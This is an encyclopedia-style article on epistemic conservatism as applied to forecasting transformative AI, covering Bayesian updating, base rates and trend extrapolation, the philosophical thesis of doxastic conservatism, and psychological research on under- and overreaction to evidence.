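# Epistemic conservatism in forecasting transformative AI

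## Forecasts of transformative AI and how evidence changes them

In debates about artificial intelligence, epistemic conservatism is the view that forecasts should rest on direct empirical evidence, established trends, comparable past cases or expert opinion, and should give little weight to abstract argument. Its proponents have usually used it to argue against short timelines, which are forecasts that AI will transform the world within a few years or decades. According to Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, they object that such forecasts are armchair speculation, a mix of hunches and long arguments that fail if one step is wrong.

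Schubert thinks the complaint may have had merit ten or even five years ago. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, one of the best-known forecasts of that time, compared projected computing power with estimates of what the human brain uses, and gave a median date of around 2052 for when training transformative AI would become feasible. The estimate shifted by several decades depending on which biological process Cotra used for comparison. Since then, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has begun to measure the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time, and customers have begun to pay fast-growing amounts for AI. Schubert argues that both trends now count against very long timelines, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects revenue growth to slow dramatically.

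Many sceptics deny that this amounts to evidence. The forum essay *beware of non evidence based argumentation* accuses advocates of short timelines of a "thorough lack of any evidence", and objects especially to people who cite coding benchmarks as if they measured all work. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, argues that the revenue growth is just as consistent with an investment bubble or with useful but narrow products. Judging between the two camps requires knowing which event a forecast is about and how far a given piece of evidence should shift the forecast.

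### Transformative AI and other milestones

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 described it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters often make this definition measurable, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

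An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution over years, because a single year leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Ord also describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution at that time peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval extended past 2050.

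The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. Surveys often define human-level AI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of this was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median date for every occupation becoming automatable was 2098. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, so the difference in definition can hardly explain the 56-year gap. The survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but part of it may come from how the questions were posed.

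"Full automation of remote work" is a narrower target, covering what a person can do through a computer but not nursing, plumbing or anything else that would need a capable robot. The researcher Ege Erdil's median for it is 2045, which Forethought offers as a good example of a long timeline. That is later than the survey's date for the harder milestone because Erdil expected slower progress than the median respondent did. Two people's dates can therefore differ both because they are forecasting different milestones and because they expect different rates of progress, and a reader who sees only the dates cannot separate these effects.

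"Explosive growth" is a claim about the economy. If world output now grows by about 3% a year, a tenfold acceleration would mean about 30%. A forecaster can expect human-level AI soon and still reject explosive growth. In a survey that Schubert discusses, economists projected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030.

Part of the reason is the delay between a capability and its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when firms use it widely and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so AI may not take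 as long. Still, a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work, by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Other writers consider when human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, which is one of several dates listed in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

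### How evidence moves a probability

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move. The prior is the probability that the forecaster gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds, which set the chance for a hypothesis against the chance against it, so that a probability of 1% becomes odds of 1 to 99:

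posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, then sees evidence that is 50 times more likely if it will arrive by then than if it won't. The odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, which is a probability of 50 / (50 + 99), or about 34%.

Because of the low prior, the cautious forecaster still thinks the hypothesis more likely false than true, whereas someone who had started at even odds would have ended at 98% on the same evidence. But the cautious forecaster's probability has risen from 1% to 34%, so it would be a mistake to keep treating the idea as too far-fetched to plan for. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would bring the odds to 2,500:99, or about 96%. Independence is hard to satisfy, however. Two benchmarks that both test coding overlap heavily, and multiplying their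 likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

It also matters how low the prior is. If the prior is one in a million, evidence of the same strength raises the probability to about one in 20,000. A conservative forecaster can start with a low prior but has to state it as a number, because otherwise nobody can say what evidence would be enough.

Much of the disagreement between Schubert and the critics is about likelihood ratios, though they do not put it that way. Bouchard's claim that a bubble would also produce fast-growing revenue amounts to a ratio close to 1. Bouchard also cites Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, who holds that METR's chart of task lengths should produce no update, which means a ratio of exactly 1. Another commenter, JoshYou, responds that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had tripled its revenue in a single quarter. JoshYou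 takes this to rule out that language models are just one more advance on the scale of the internet or the smartphone, but calls it "strongly suggestive", short of proof, that transformative AI is imminent. JoshYou is right to distinguish the two conclusions, because evidence can be very improbable on one hypothesis and still do little to separate the hypotheses that remain.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the presenter Rob Wiblin took a similar approach to the news of early 2026. Wiblin found METR's chart impressive but changed the forecast very little in response, because task lengths had kept doubling every four months, as expected. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year earlier than expected, which suggested a sooner date, but AI's continuing trouble with messy real-world work suggested a later one. One of Wiblin's examples is a Stockholm café managed by an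 AI that ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On balance, Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year.

A sharper revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" arriving before 2029. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. By 10 November,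 every member of the group thought it likely to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

How strongly the finding counts against the model depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares the 4% with the probability of the same finding under a rival model. If a rival with faster feedback from AI to AI research had put that probability at 40%, the finding would favour the rival by ten to one, but if the rival had also put it at 4%, the finding would favour neither model. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why their model failed, so the size of their revision rests partly on judgement. Evidence can also move forecasts later. Between 2023 and Ord's essay in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution moved later, while Erdil's moved earlier.

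### Base rates, reference classes and trends

The prior has to come from outside Bayes' rule. One common source is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If one in fifty much-praised inventions had changed the economy as deeply as industrialisation did, the base rate would be 2%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about a new much-praised invention could use 2% as the prior.

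The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster counts to get a base rate. AI belongs to many reference classes, including software and general-purpose technologies like electricity. Each class has its own base rate, so the choice of class can largely determine the forecast before the forecaster considers any evidence about AI.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on text-based job tasks. They found that AI's success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if recent trends persist, AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time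 by 2030.

Forecasters apply caution when deciding how far to trust a model. In August 2026, a model used by Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a 70% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030. This means AI for which a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI coding. Halstead thought 70% was too confident, partly because the model left out some factors, and lowered the estimate to 60%.

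### Forecasts and capabilities in late 2026

By late 2026 published forecasts ran from the following year to the end of the century, though for different milestones. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expected human-level cognition within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites a later forecast, an expert panel's median of 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work. The AI Impacts respondents' date for automating every occupation was later still. Claude and Levent Alpoge had already proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about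 the distribution of prime numbers, as *AI #196* records. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses records of actual use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing.

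## Epistemic conservatism in philosophy and psychology

In philosophy, epistemic conservatism is the thesis that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. The thesis is not specifically about base rates or trends. Psychologists use "conservatism" to mean a habit of changing one's mind too little when new evidence comes in. Both senses are easy to confuse with the forecasting one, but neither gives a reason to expect AI to transform the world late rather than early.

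### The thesis and its varieties

In its weak form, epistemic conservatism is the thesis that believing a proposition gives a person some reason to keep believing it, though contrary evidence can outweigh that reason. Roderick Chisholm defended a version in 1980. He held that whatever we find ourselves believing has some presumption in its favour unless our other beliefs explicitly contradict it, and he ranked this as the lowest degree of justification.

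Hamid Vahid argued in a 2004 survey that philosophers were defending several different theses under one name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*, which Vahid also wrote, keeps the survey's division into three:

- Differential conservatism: a person may keep a belief after learning of a rival that the evidence supports equally well.
- Perseverance conservatism: a person may go on holding a belief until some particular reason to drop it turns up.
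- Generation conservatism: holding a belief gives that belief some measure of justification.

Generation conservatism is the standard version and the most controversial, because it makes belief a source of justification. The other two only permit people to keep believing what they already believe. A philosopher can accept one of the three and reject another. Vahid prefers the label "doxastic", meaning "to do with belief", because "epistemic conservatism" also names a view about perception. On that view, people need justification for trusting their senses before what they see can justify anything.

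Kevin McCain gave the thesis a more careful form in 2008. In this version, a person who believes p is justified in keeping the belief until something defeats it, provided that p is not incoherent. The belief is defeated only if the person has better reasons for believing not-p than for believing p, or if the reasons on each side are equally good and not-p fits the person's other beliefs at least as well as p does. McCain excludes p from those other beliefs, along with anything that depends directly on p for its justification, so that p cannot count as support for itself.

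An example from Richard Feldman shows the purpose of the condition about ties. Detective Jones knows that either Lefty or Righty committed a crime, and has equally good reasons to suspect each. Suppose Jones happened to hear the evidence against Lefty first and came to believe that Lefty did it. Differential conservatism would let Jones go on believing this after hearing the case against Righty, which seems wrong. On McCain's version, Jones has to suspend judgement, unless Lefty's guilt fits better with Jones's other beliefs.

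### Arguments for keeping a belief

The most obvious argument for epistemic conservatism is that it saves effort. Memory is limited, rethinking takes time, and people who reopened every question would get little else done. But this shows only that conservatism is convenient, because the effort needed to change a belief doesn't make the belief more likely to be true.

Lawrence Sklar's 1975 argument starts from how people justify beliefs in practice. They test a claim against background beliefs that nobody is questioning at the time, which serve as the evidence. Two people with different background beliefs can therefore each reach a well-supported body of beliefs that contradicts the other's. Sklar responded to this problem with differential conservatism, the view that people should not drop a hypothesis merely because they learn of an incompatible one that is equally good.

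Vahid objects that the background beliefs need justification too. Sklar could not say that they are justified by being believed, because he rejected generation conservatism as too strong. If they are justified instead by fitting together with everything else the person believes, then fit justifies beliefs and the conservative rule is unnecessary.

Gilbert Harman's 1986 argument began from the fact that most people have forgotten the evidence for many of their beliefs. Experiments have also found that people tend to keep a belief after hearing that its original source was unreliable, because they do not remember that the belief came from there. Harman contrasted two theories of when it is rational to keep a belief. On what he called the foundations theory, people need a positive reason for each belief they keep, which would mean keeping track of their original grounds. On the coherence theory,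 they may keep a belief unless they have a special reason to revise it. Harman preferred the coherence theory because nobody can keep track of all their original grounds. Perseverance conservatism is the practical consequence of that theory.

David Christensen replied in 1994 that cases of forgotten evidence can be explained without any conservative principle. In his example, a person believes that India has more people than the United States but cannot remember where the belief came from. Keeping this belief seems reasonable. If the same person flips a coin and, without looking, decides to believe that it landed tails, keeping that belief seems unreasonable, although the person can cite no grounds for either belief. Christensen attributes the difference to background beliefs. The person can assume that the belief about India came from a reliable source, and has often heard the two countries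 discussed without anyone contradicting it.

Vahid thinks the comparison fails because the coin-flipper never had any evidence to forget. He adds that even the person in the India case has forgotten only the name of the source, when the important thing is that the source was reliable. That second point seems to help Christensen more than Harman, since it means the person still has evidence. Testing Harman's argument would require someone who has lost every trace of the original grounds, including any reason to trust their own memory, and such people must be rare. Vahid's own explanation is that a belief formed on good grounds can stay justified after its owner can no longer show that it is.

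A broader argument for conservatism is that there is no alternative. Someone who threw out every belief that was less than certain would have nothing left to reason with, not even a view about which methods of reasoning are reliable. Since inquiry has to start from what people already believe, the argument goes, those beliefs must have some standing to begin with. Roger White argued in 2007 that a person who trusts their present perspective will expect any change of mind to be for the worse, and so has a motive to avoid hearing objections. He took this as a reason to reject the argument for conservatism, since nobody endorses that attitude.

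Conservatism has a more limited defence when evidence gets worse over time. Schwarz's *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* argues that people whose later evidence reveals less about where they are in the world than their earlier evidence did should keep the beliefs that the better evidence supported. If they adjusted those beliefs to fit only their current evidence, they would foreseeably become less accurate, and a bettor could offer them a set of wagers on which they were certain to lose. In these cases, good evidence once supported the belief, which is a stronger reason to keep it than merely already holding it.

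### Objections to letting a belief support itself

Critics have focused on generation conservatism, and their main objection is that a belief cannot add to its own support. Suppose the evidence makes p 70% likely. If believing p counts in its favour, a person could raise the figure to, say, 75% by coming to believe p, without learning anything. Philosophers call this the boost problem. The related conversion problem arises when the evidence for two incompatible hypotheses is equally good. The right response is to suspend judgement, yet a person could apparently turn either hypothesis into a justified belief just by believing it.

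McCain's condition about ties handles conversion the same way it handles Detective Jones. He replies to the boost problem in two ways. He denies that new evidence must always make a belief better justified, since some evidence is redundant. He also holds that a belief "is not counted among S's reasons", where S is the believer. On this view, believing p is roughly like lacking contrary evidence, in that it is a condition that has to hold and not something to weigh.

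The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article describes this as puzzling, because if the belief is not a reason, something else must be. Vahid concludes that evidence and coherence provide most of the justification in McCain's version, which seems largely right. When the evidence favours not-p, the believer has to give p up, and when the evidence is tied, coherence settles the matter. The belief itself makes a difference mainly when the evidence favours p only slightly. Someone who already believes p may then keep believing it, even though the same evidence might be too weak to justify a new belief in p.

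Richard Foley objected in 1983 that conservatism seems to make an irrational belief rational. In his example, a person believes a hypothesis although, in the circumstances, it would be more reasonable to believe the opposite. The usual reply is that the example is ambiguous. If the person has better reasons for the opposite view, conservatives agree that the belief is unjustified, and McCain's first kind of defeat covers it. If the person has no evidence either way, Foley cannot assume that the opposite belief is more reasonable, because that is the point in dispute.

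Christensen's unseen coin example is harder to dismiss. Ted Poston has suggested that belief contributes to justification only when a person has no evidence for or against it. On that view, someone could sincerely say "it landed tails, but I have no evidence that it did", which sounds close to a contradiction. McCain's version of conservatism handles the case better. Heads and tails have equal support and fit equally well with everything else the person believes, so the belief in tails is immediately defeated. But this answer also limits how much merely holding a belief can justify.

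### Two forecasters with the same evidence

Suppose that Ines and Paul have read the same surveys, benchmark results and revenue figures. Ines believes that transformative AI will arrive before 2040, Paul believes that it won't, and the evidence supports both views equally well. Differential conservatism allows both to keep their beliefs. Under generation conservatism, each person's belief gains a little support because that person holds it. If they had started with each other's beliefs, they could have kept those instead.

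McCain's version gives a more complicated result but is no more help in determining the date. If Ines also believes that AI will soon automate most AI research, and Paul believes that new technologies always take decades to spread, each forecast fits its owner's other beliefs better than the alternative would. Both may keep their forecasts, as long as those other beliefs do not rest on the forecasts. If neither date fits better, both should suspend judgement.

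White and Abelard Podgorski use this sort of case to object to conservatism. Two people can have very different but equally coherent outlooks, and conservatism counts both as justified. But if Ines accepts that Paul's outlook is just as rational, it is unclear why Ines should not feel free to adopt it. Some philosophers don't mind this, because they think the same evidence can permit more than one opinion. Those who think it permits at most one must conclude that Ines or Paul has made a mistake, and conservatism gives them no way to tell which of the two has.

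Ines might also wonder whether to be so sure after meeting someone who explains the same evidence equally well. Vahid argues against Sklar that each new rival of equal merit is a sign that the believer may have misjudged the evidence, so confidence ought to drop after several of them. Marc Moffett replies that almost any belief has rivals that fit the evidence, so people who gave way to all of them would end up neutral about nearly everything. This reply works better for yes-or-no beliefs than for forecasts, because a forecaster can become less confident without becoming neutral, for example by going from 80% to 70%.

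Once the two forecasters state probabilities, Bayes' rule already accounts for whatever was sensible in keeping their existing views. Suppose Ines gives an 80% probability that transformative AI will arrive before 2040 and Paul gives 20%. Without new evidence, neither should change their estimate. If they then see evidence that is four times as likely if it arrives before 2040 as if it does not, Ines should move to about 94% and Paul to 50%. Paul should not update less because of a longstanding belief in a later date. The 20% already reflects the weight of Paul's earlier evidence, so giving the belief extra credit would count that evidence twice.

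In 2016 Podgorski proposed a version of conservatism in which people may leave a belief alone until they have a special reason to reconsider it, such as much better evidence than they had before or high stakes. This seems the most sensible version for forecasters, although it still doesn't favour any particular date. Ines and Paul would soon have to reconsider their beliefs under it, since the evidence about AI changes by the month and people are making large decisions based on it.

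Perseverance conservatism can be awkward for forecasters who distrust abstract argument. Suppose someone came to believe in short timelines years ago through a long theoretical argument and has since forgotten the argument. Harman's principle permits them to keep the belief if they have no special reason to give it up. A conservative in the forecasting sense would say that the belief deserved little weight in the first place because it came from a long theoretical argument.

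### Edwards and slow updating

In psychology, conservatism is a mistake people make when they revise their opinions. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013, an online reissue of a 1968 paper) compared people's judgements with the results of Bayes' rule. People revised their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the correct answer, but by too little. It took roughly two to five observations to move them as far as one observation should have.

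His best-known example uses two bags of poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by flipping a fair coin and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

Most subjects said around 70%. The right answer is about 97%, and Bogomolny, in *Bayesian Odds*, works through the calculation. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blue chips therefore cancel out four of the red ones, which leaves four red chips to count:

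(7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6, or odds of 29.6 to 1, which is a probability of 96.7%

An answer of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, which a single red chip would justify. The typical subject treated a surplus of four red chips as a surplus of one, a factor of four that falls within Edwards's range of two to five.

Edwards thought the main cause of this conservatism, or at least a major one, was that people understood what each chip meant on its own but did not combine the evidence from several chips properly. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports some of the earlier experiments. In them, the shortfall did not depend on the prior probabilities, stayed constant as subjects saw more data, and shrank when each piece of data was less informative.

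Whether forecasters are conservative in Edwards's sense depends on how far they update on evidence, not on how low their forecasts are. A sceptic who moves from 1% to 34% on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 has updated as far as Bayes' rule requires. An enthusiast who moves from 50% to only 70% on the same evidence has updated far too little, but still gives the higher forecast.

### Doubts about the finding

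Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in belief revision and participant skepticism*, suggest that people in these experiments may not treat what the experimenter tells them as fully reliable. Less reliable evidence should change a person's beliefs less, so some apparent conservatism could be a reasonable response to doubt rather than a mistake.

A rough calculation suggests that distrust could explain part of the shortfall, but could explain all of it only if the subject were very suspicious. Suppose a subject thinks that half of the reported colours are real draws and the other half are random, with red and blue equally likely. Each net red chip then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 7/3, and the correct answer falls from 97% to about 84%. To bring it down to 70%, the subject would have to think that nearly three-quarters of the reports were random.

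Research on weaker evidence poses a more serious challenge. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people usually know which way news should shift their beliefs but are unsure how far, so they make a moderate shift that is too large for weak news and too small for strong news. Earlier experiments had mostly used strong signals, so they mostly found underreaction.

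To test this, Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a single card from one of two decks and asked them to estimate the probability that it came from each. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse. When the decks were very different, people reacted too little, as in the older studies. When fewer than 60% of the green deck's cards were spades, they reacted too much, and with very weak signals they acted as if the card were twice as informative as it was. Edwards's chips, at 70%, were above that threshold. Because participants saw only one card, difficulty combining many observations cannot explain why they underreacted to strong signals.

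The pattern also held outside the card task. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chances during a hypothetical game. The fans overreacted to early baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to late baskets, which are strong evidence. Prices in sports betting markets and in options on the S&P 500 share index behaved similarly. In the options market, beliefs about the index moved too much while the outcome was still months away, but by about the right amount or too little in the last two weeks.

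Other work is also evidence against a general tendency to update too little. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring a hidden state, a task like identifying which bag the chips came from, but overreacted when forecasting a future outcome, which is more like predicting the colour of the next chip. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) present a model of limited attention and processing capacity that predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy.

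An AI timeline is a forecast, usually of an outcome years away, in a complex environment with noisy signals. These features all suggest that people will overreact, at least to individual news items such as one benchmark score or one failed product. Strong evidence may still move people too little. It is uncertain how well either result applies to AI, because Augenblick and colleagues assume that people can easily tell which way the news points, and AI forecasters often disagree even about that. Someone who cites Edwards to show that sceptics have updated too slowly on AI would first have to show that the evidence was strong.

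## What epistemic conservatism means in debates about AI timelines

In debates about AI, "epistemic conservatism" is a new term with no settled meaning. Writers use it in blog posts and forum comments, usually without defining it carefully. It can refer to at least five different rules, which can lead to very different forecasts from the same evidence.

### Where the term comes from

One of the earlier uses was about the danger of AI, not its timing. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, argued that machine learning researchers do too little about the danger partly because modest predictions sound "conservative" to them. In a comment that spring, Violet Hour, a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested instead that the most conservative researchers doubt abstract theoretical argument can establish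 strong conclusions without more directly relevant data, more than they fear making extreme predictions. Violet Hour called this a conservative epistemology.

Epistemic conservatism comes in degrees. Violet Hour counted the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case for existential risk from AI, as quite conservative, and "the hard-nosed lab scientist with little patience for philosophy" as more so. In this sense, people are conservative about a kind of argument, whatever its conclusion, so they should be just as unmoved by an abstract argument that machines can never match human intelligence.

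In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad holds that strong claims about the long-term future should start with very low probabilities, because each competes with countless rivals and most of them must be false. He wants "extended and rigorous argument" before he raises those probabilities, whereas the lab scientist would presumably want data. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default.

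In a May 2026 essay, Stefan Schubert applied the term to AI timelines. For Schubert, being epistemically conservative means wanting solid evidence, such as clear empirical trends, and he judges evidence by how many contestable assumptions it needs. By this standard, the Bio Anchors report is weak evidence because its comparison between brains and AI training is doubtful. METR's task lengths are better evidence because they measure what AI systems can do, and the amount customers pay for AI is better still. Schubert, who admits to "some conservative instincts", accepts that the trends could break but no longer thinks it conservative to assume they will.

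Schubert also says that expert surveys matter to epistemic conservatives, but gives the survey of economists less weight than the trends. So even in one short essay, Schubert uses the term for several rules and has to choose between them when they conflict.

The two uses differ most over extrapolation. Violet Hour's conservative wants directly relevant data, which a trend line extended ten years past the last measurement does not provide. Yarrow Bouchard made a similar objection to Schubert, calling extrapolation without a causal explanation mysticism rather than empiricism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) contrasts the two groups in its title and defends extrapolation. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* urges forecasters to become "AI empiricists" who trust company records of real work over extended benchmark trends. Someone who extends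 METR's trend line is therefore a conservative by Schubert's standard but a theorist by that paper's.

The older term "outside view" had the same problem. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, found people using it for trend extrapolation, deference to large groups, intuitive corrections for bias and a general distrust of weird ideas. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. People even called Cotra's model both an outside view and its supposed opposite, an inside view. Kokotajlo worried that the good reputation of reference classes was giving other methods undeserved credibility, and he recommended naming the specific method instead. Doing so would also improve most arguments about epistemic conservatism.

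### Five rules with one name

- Demand for direct evidence: give little weight to a theoretical argument unless closely relevant data support it.
- Reliance on base rates: start from a base rate, and require good evidence before moving far from it.
- Trust in established trends: expect a measured pattern to continue unless there is a specific reason for it to break.
- Deference to experts: adopt the forecast of people who know the subject, even if one's own reasoning points elsewhere.
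- Preference for forecasts that sound normal: distrust a forecast because it describes a strange world.

The five rules often lead to the same conclusion. For most of the history of AI, a forecaster could follow all of them and conclude that nothing dramatic would happen soon, which may be why people have seldom needed to distinguish them.

The preference for normal-sounding forecasts is the hardest to defend as it stands. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, takes seriously the common reaction that transformative AI this century is "too wild" to believe, and admits to having had it at first. He suggests that such reactions usually reflect some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says that a startup will be the next Google, the listener can point to the huge number of startups that did not become Google. Others can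 then check the numbers and ask what makes this startup different. A feeling of strangeness that nobody can explain in this way is weak evidence.

Bensinger objects that people confuse "sounds normal" with "robust to uncertainty". A forecast is robust if it would hold up under many different assumptions, and a normal-sounding forecast may depend on a single one, such as that AI will stop improving soon. Citing Karnofsky, Bensinger adds that every consistent view of AI and technological progress has at least one wild implication. Even growth at today's rate cannot continue forever, and Karnofsky puts the limit at roughly 80 more centuries. That is a fair point about the very long run, but it hardly counts against a forecast of ordinary growth for the next ten years.

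### How the rules differ from humility and caution

Humility about one's own judgement differs from the five conservative rules because it makes a forecast broader, whereas they usually make it later. In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. A forecaster that confident would have to assume that equally capable people rarely see the matter more clearly. Taking the disagreement seriously means giving some probability to dates that seem too early as well as dates that seem too late.

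A conservative forecast can therefore be immodest. Someone who is 99% sure that growth will stay ordinary until 2060 may sound cautious, but claims far more knowledge than Ord does. Chappell similarly argues that Thorstad is far too confident about what technology will be unable to do centuries from now.

Ord also thinks that some of the disagreement over timelines is about emphasis. More conservative people tend to say that transformative AI is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. People worried about the risks tend to say that it could happen within a few years. Both statements are true under Ord's probability distribution, so people who make them could agree on all the probabilities.

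Epistemic conservatism is also separate from caution in decisions. Bensinger quotes a 2001 example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about building a toll bridge. A conservative estimate of revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, someone can expect transformative AI to arrive late and still prepare for it to arrive early. People can also be conservative about evidence but incautious about a danger. Violet Hour's example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people, including epidemiologists, said that evidence for masks was lacking but did not suggest wearing them anyway.

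### Applying all five rules to one case

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI will raise world economic growth to 30% a year by the end of 2036. AI systems are completing longer and longer tasks, but the world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate of about 3%.

METR's recent data had shown task lengths doubling about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

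Suppose that AI systems can now complete 16-hour tasks half the time, and that this time horizon keeps doubling every four months. It would reach a working month, or 160 hours, after log₂(160/16) ≈ 3.3 doublings, which take about 13 months. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about seven doublings, or 28 months. An economy growing at 3% a year would be only 7% larger by then.

Forecasters who trust established trends get conflicting answers depending on which trend they extend. If the trend in the length of tasks AI can do continues, AI will be doing year-long tasks by spring 2029, which makes a large economic effect by 2036 easier to believe. If the economic growth trend of the past two centuries continues, there will be no such effect. The growth trend also depends on where the forecaster starts measuring. Growth has mostly accelerated over the whole of economic history,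 and Karnofsky cites a projection from that longer record that implies growth above 30% a year at some point between 2043 and 2065. That is after 2036 but much sooner than the trend of the past two centuries would suggest.

The task trend also isn't enough to predict economic growth. To predict 30% growth from AI systems that can do year-long tasks, a forecaster needs a theory of how firms would use those systems, how much work would remain for people and what else might limit production. Forecasters who demand direct evidence discount this kind of abstract argument. A forecaster who follows both rules could accept METR's entire trend and still refuse to draw an economic conclusion from it.

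Forecasters can demand direct evidence without rejecting METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

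A factor of 2.3 matters little for the dates. It is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it would move the date when AI can do year-long tasks by only about five months in either direction. It would be more worrying if METR had used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, because that could change the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

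A stricter follower of the rule would ask whether the tasks resemble the work that matters. Tasks are easier to score when a computer can check the answer, and training methods that reward correct answers have helped most with coding and mathematics. METR's update also included tasks that need judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. This is direct evidence that models are weak at choosing what research is worth doing, although it comes from only two tasks.

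Forecasters who demand direct evidence for a claim and don't find it can conclude that the claim is "not shown", but this doesn't give it a probability. If they treat "not shown" as "unlikely", they are also relying on either a base rate or a preference for what sounds normal.

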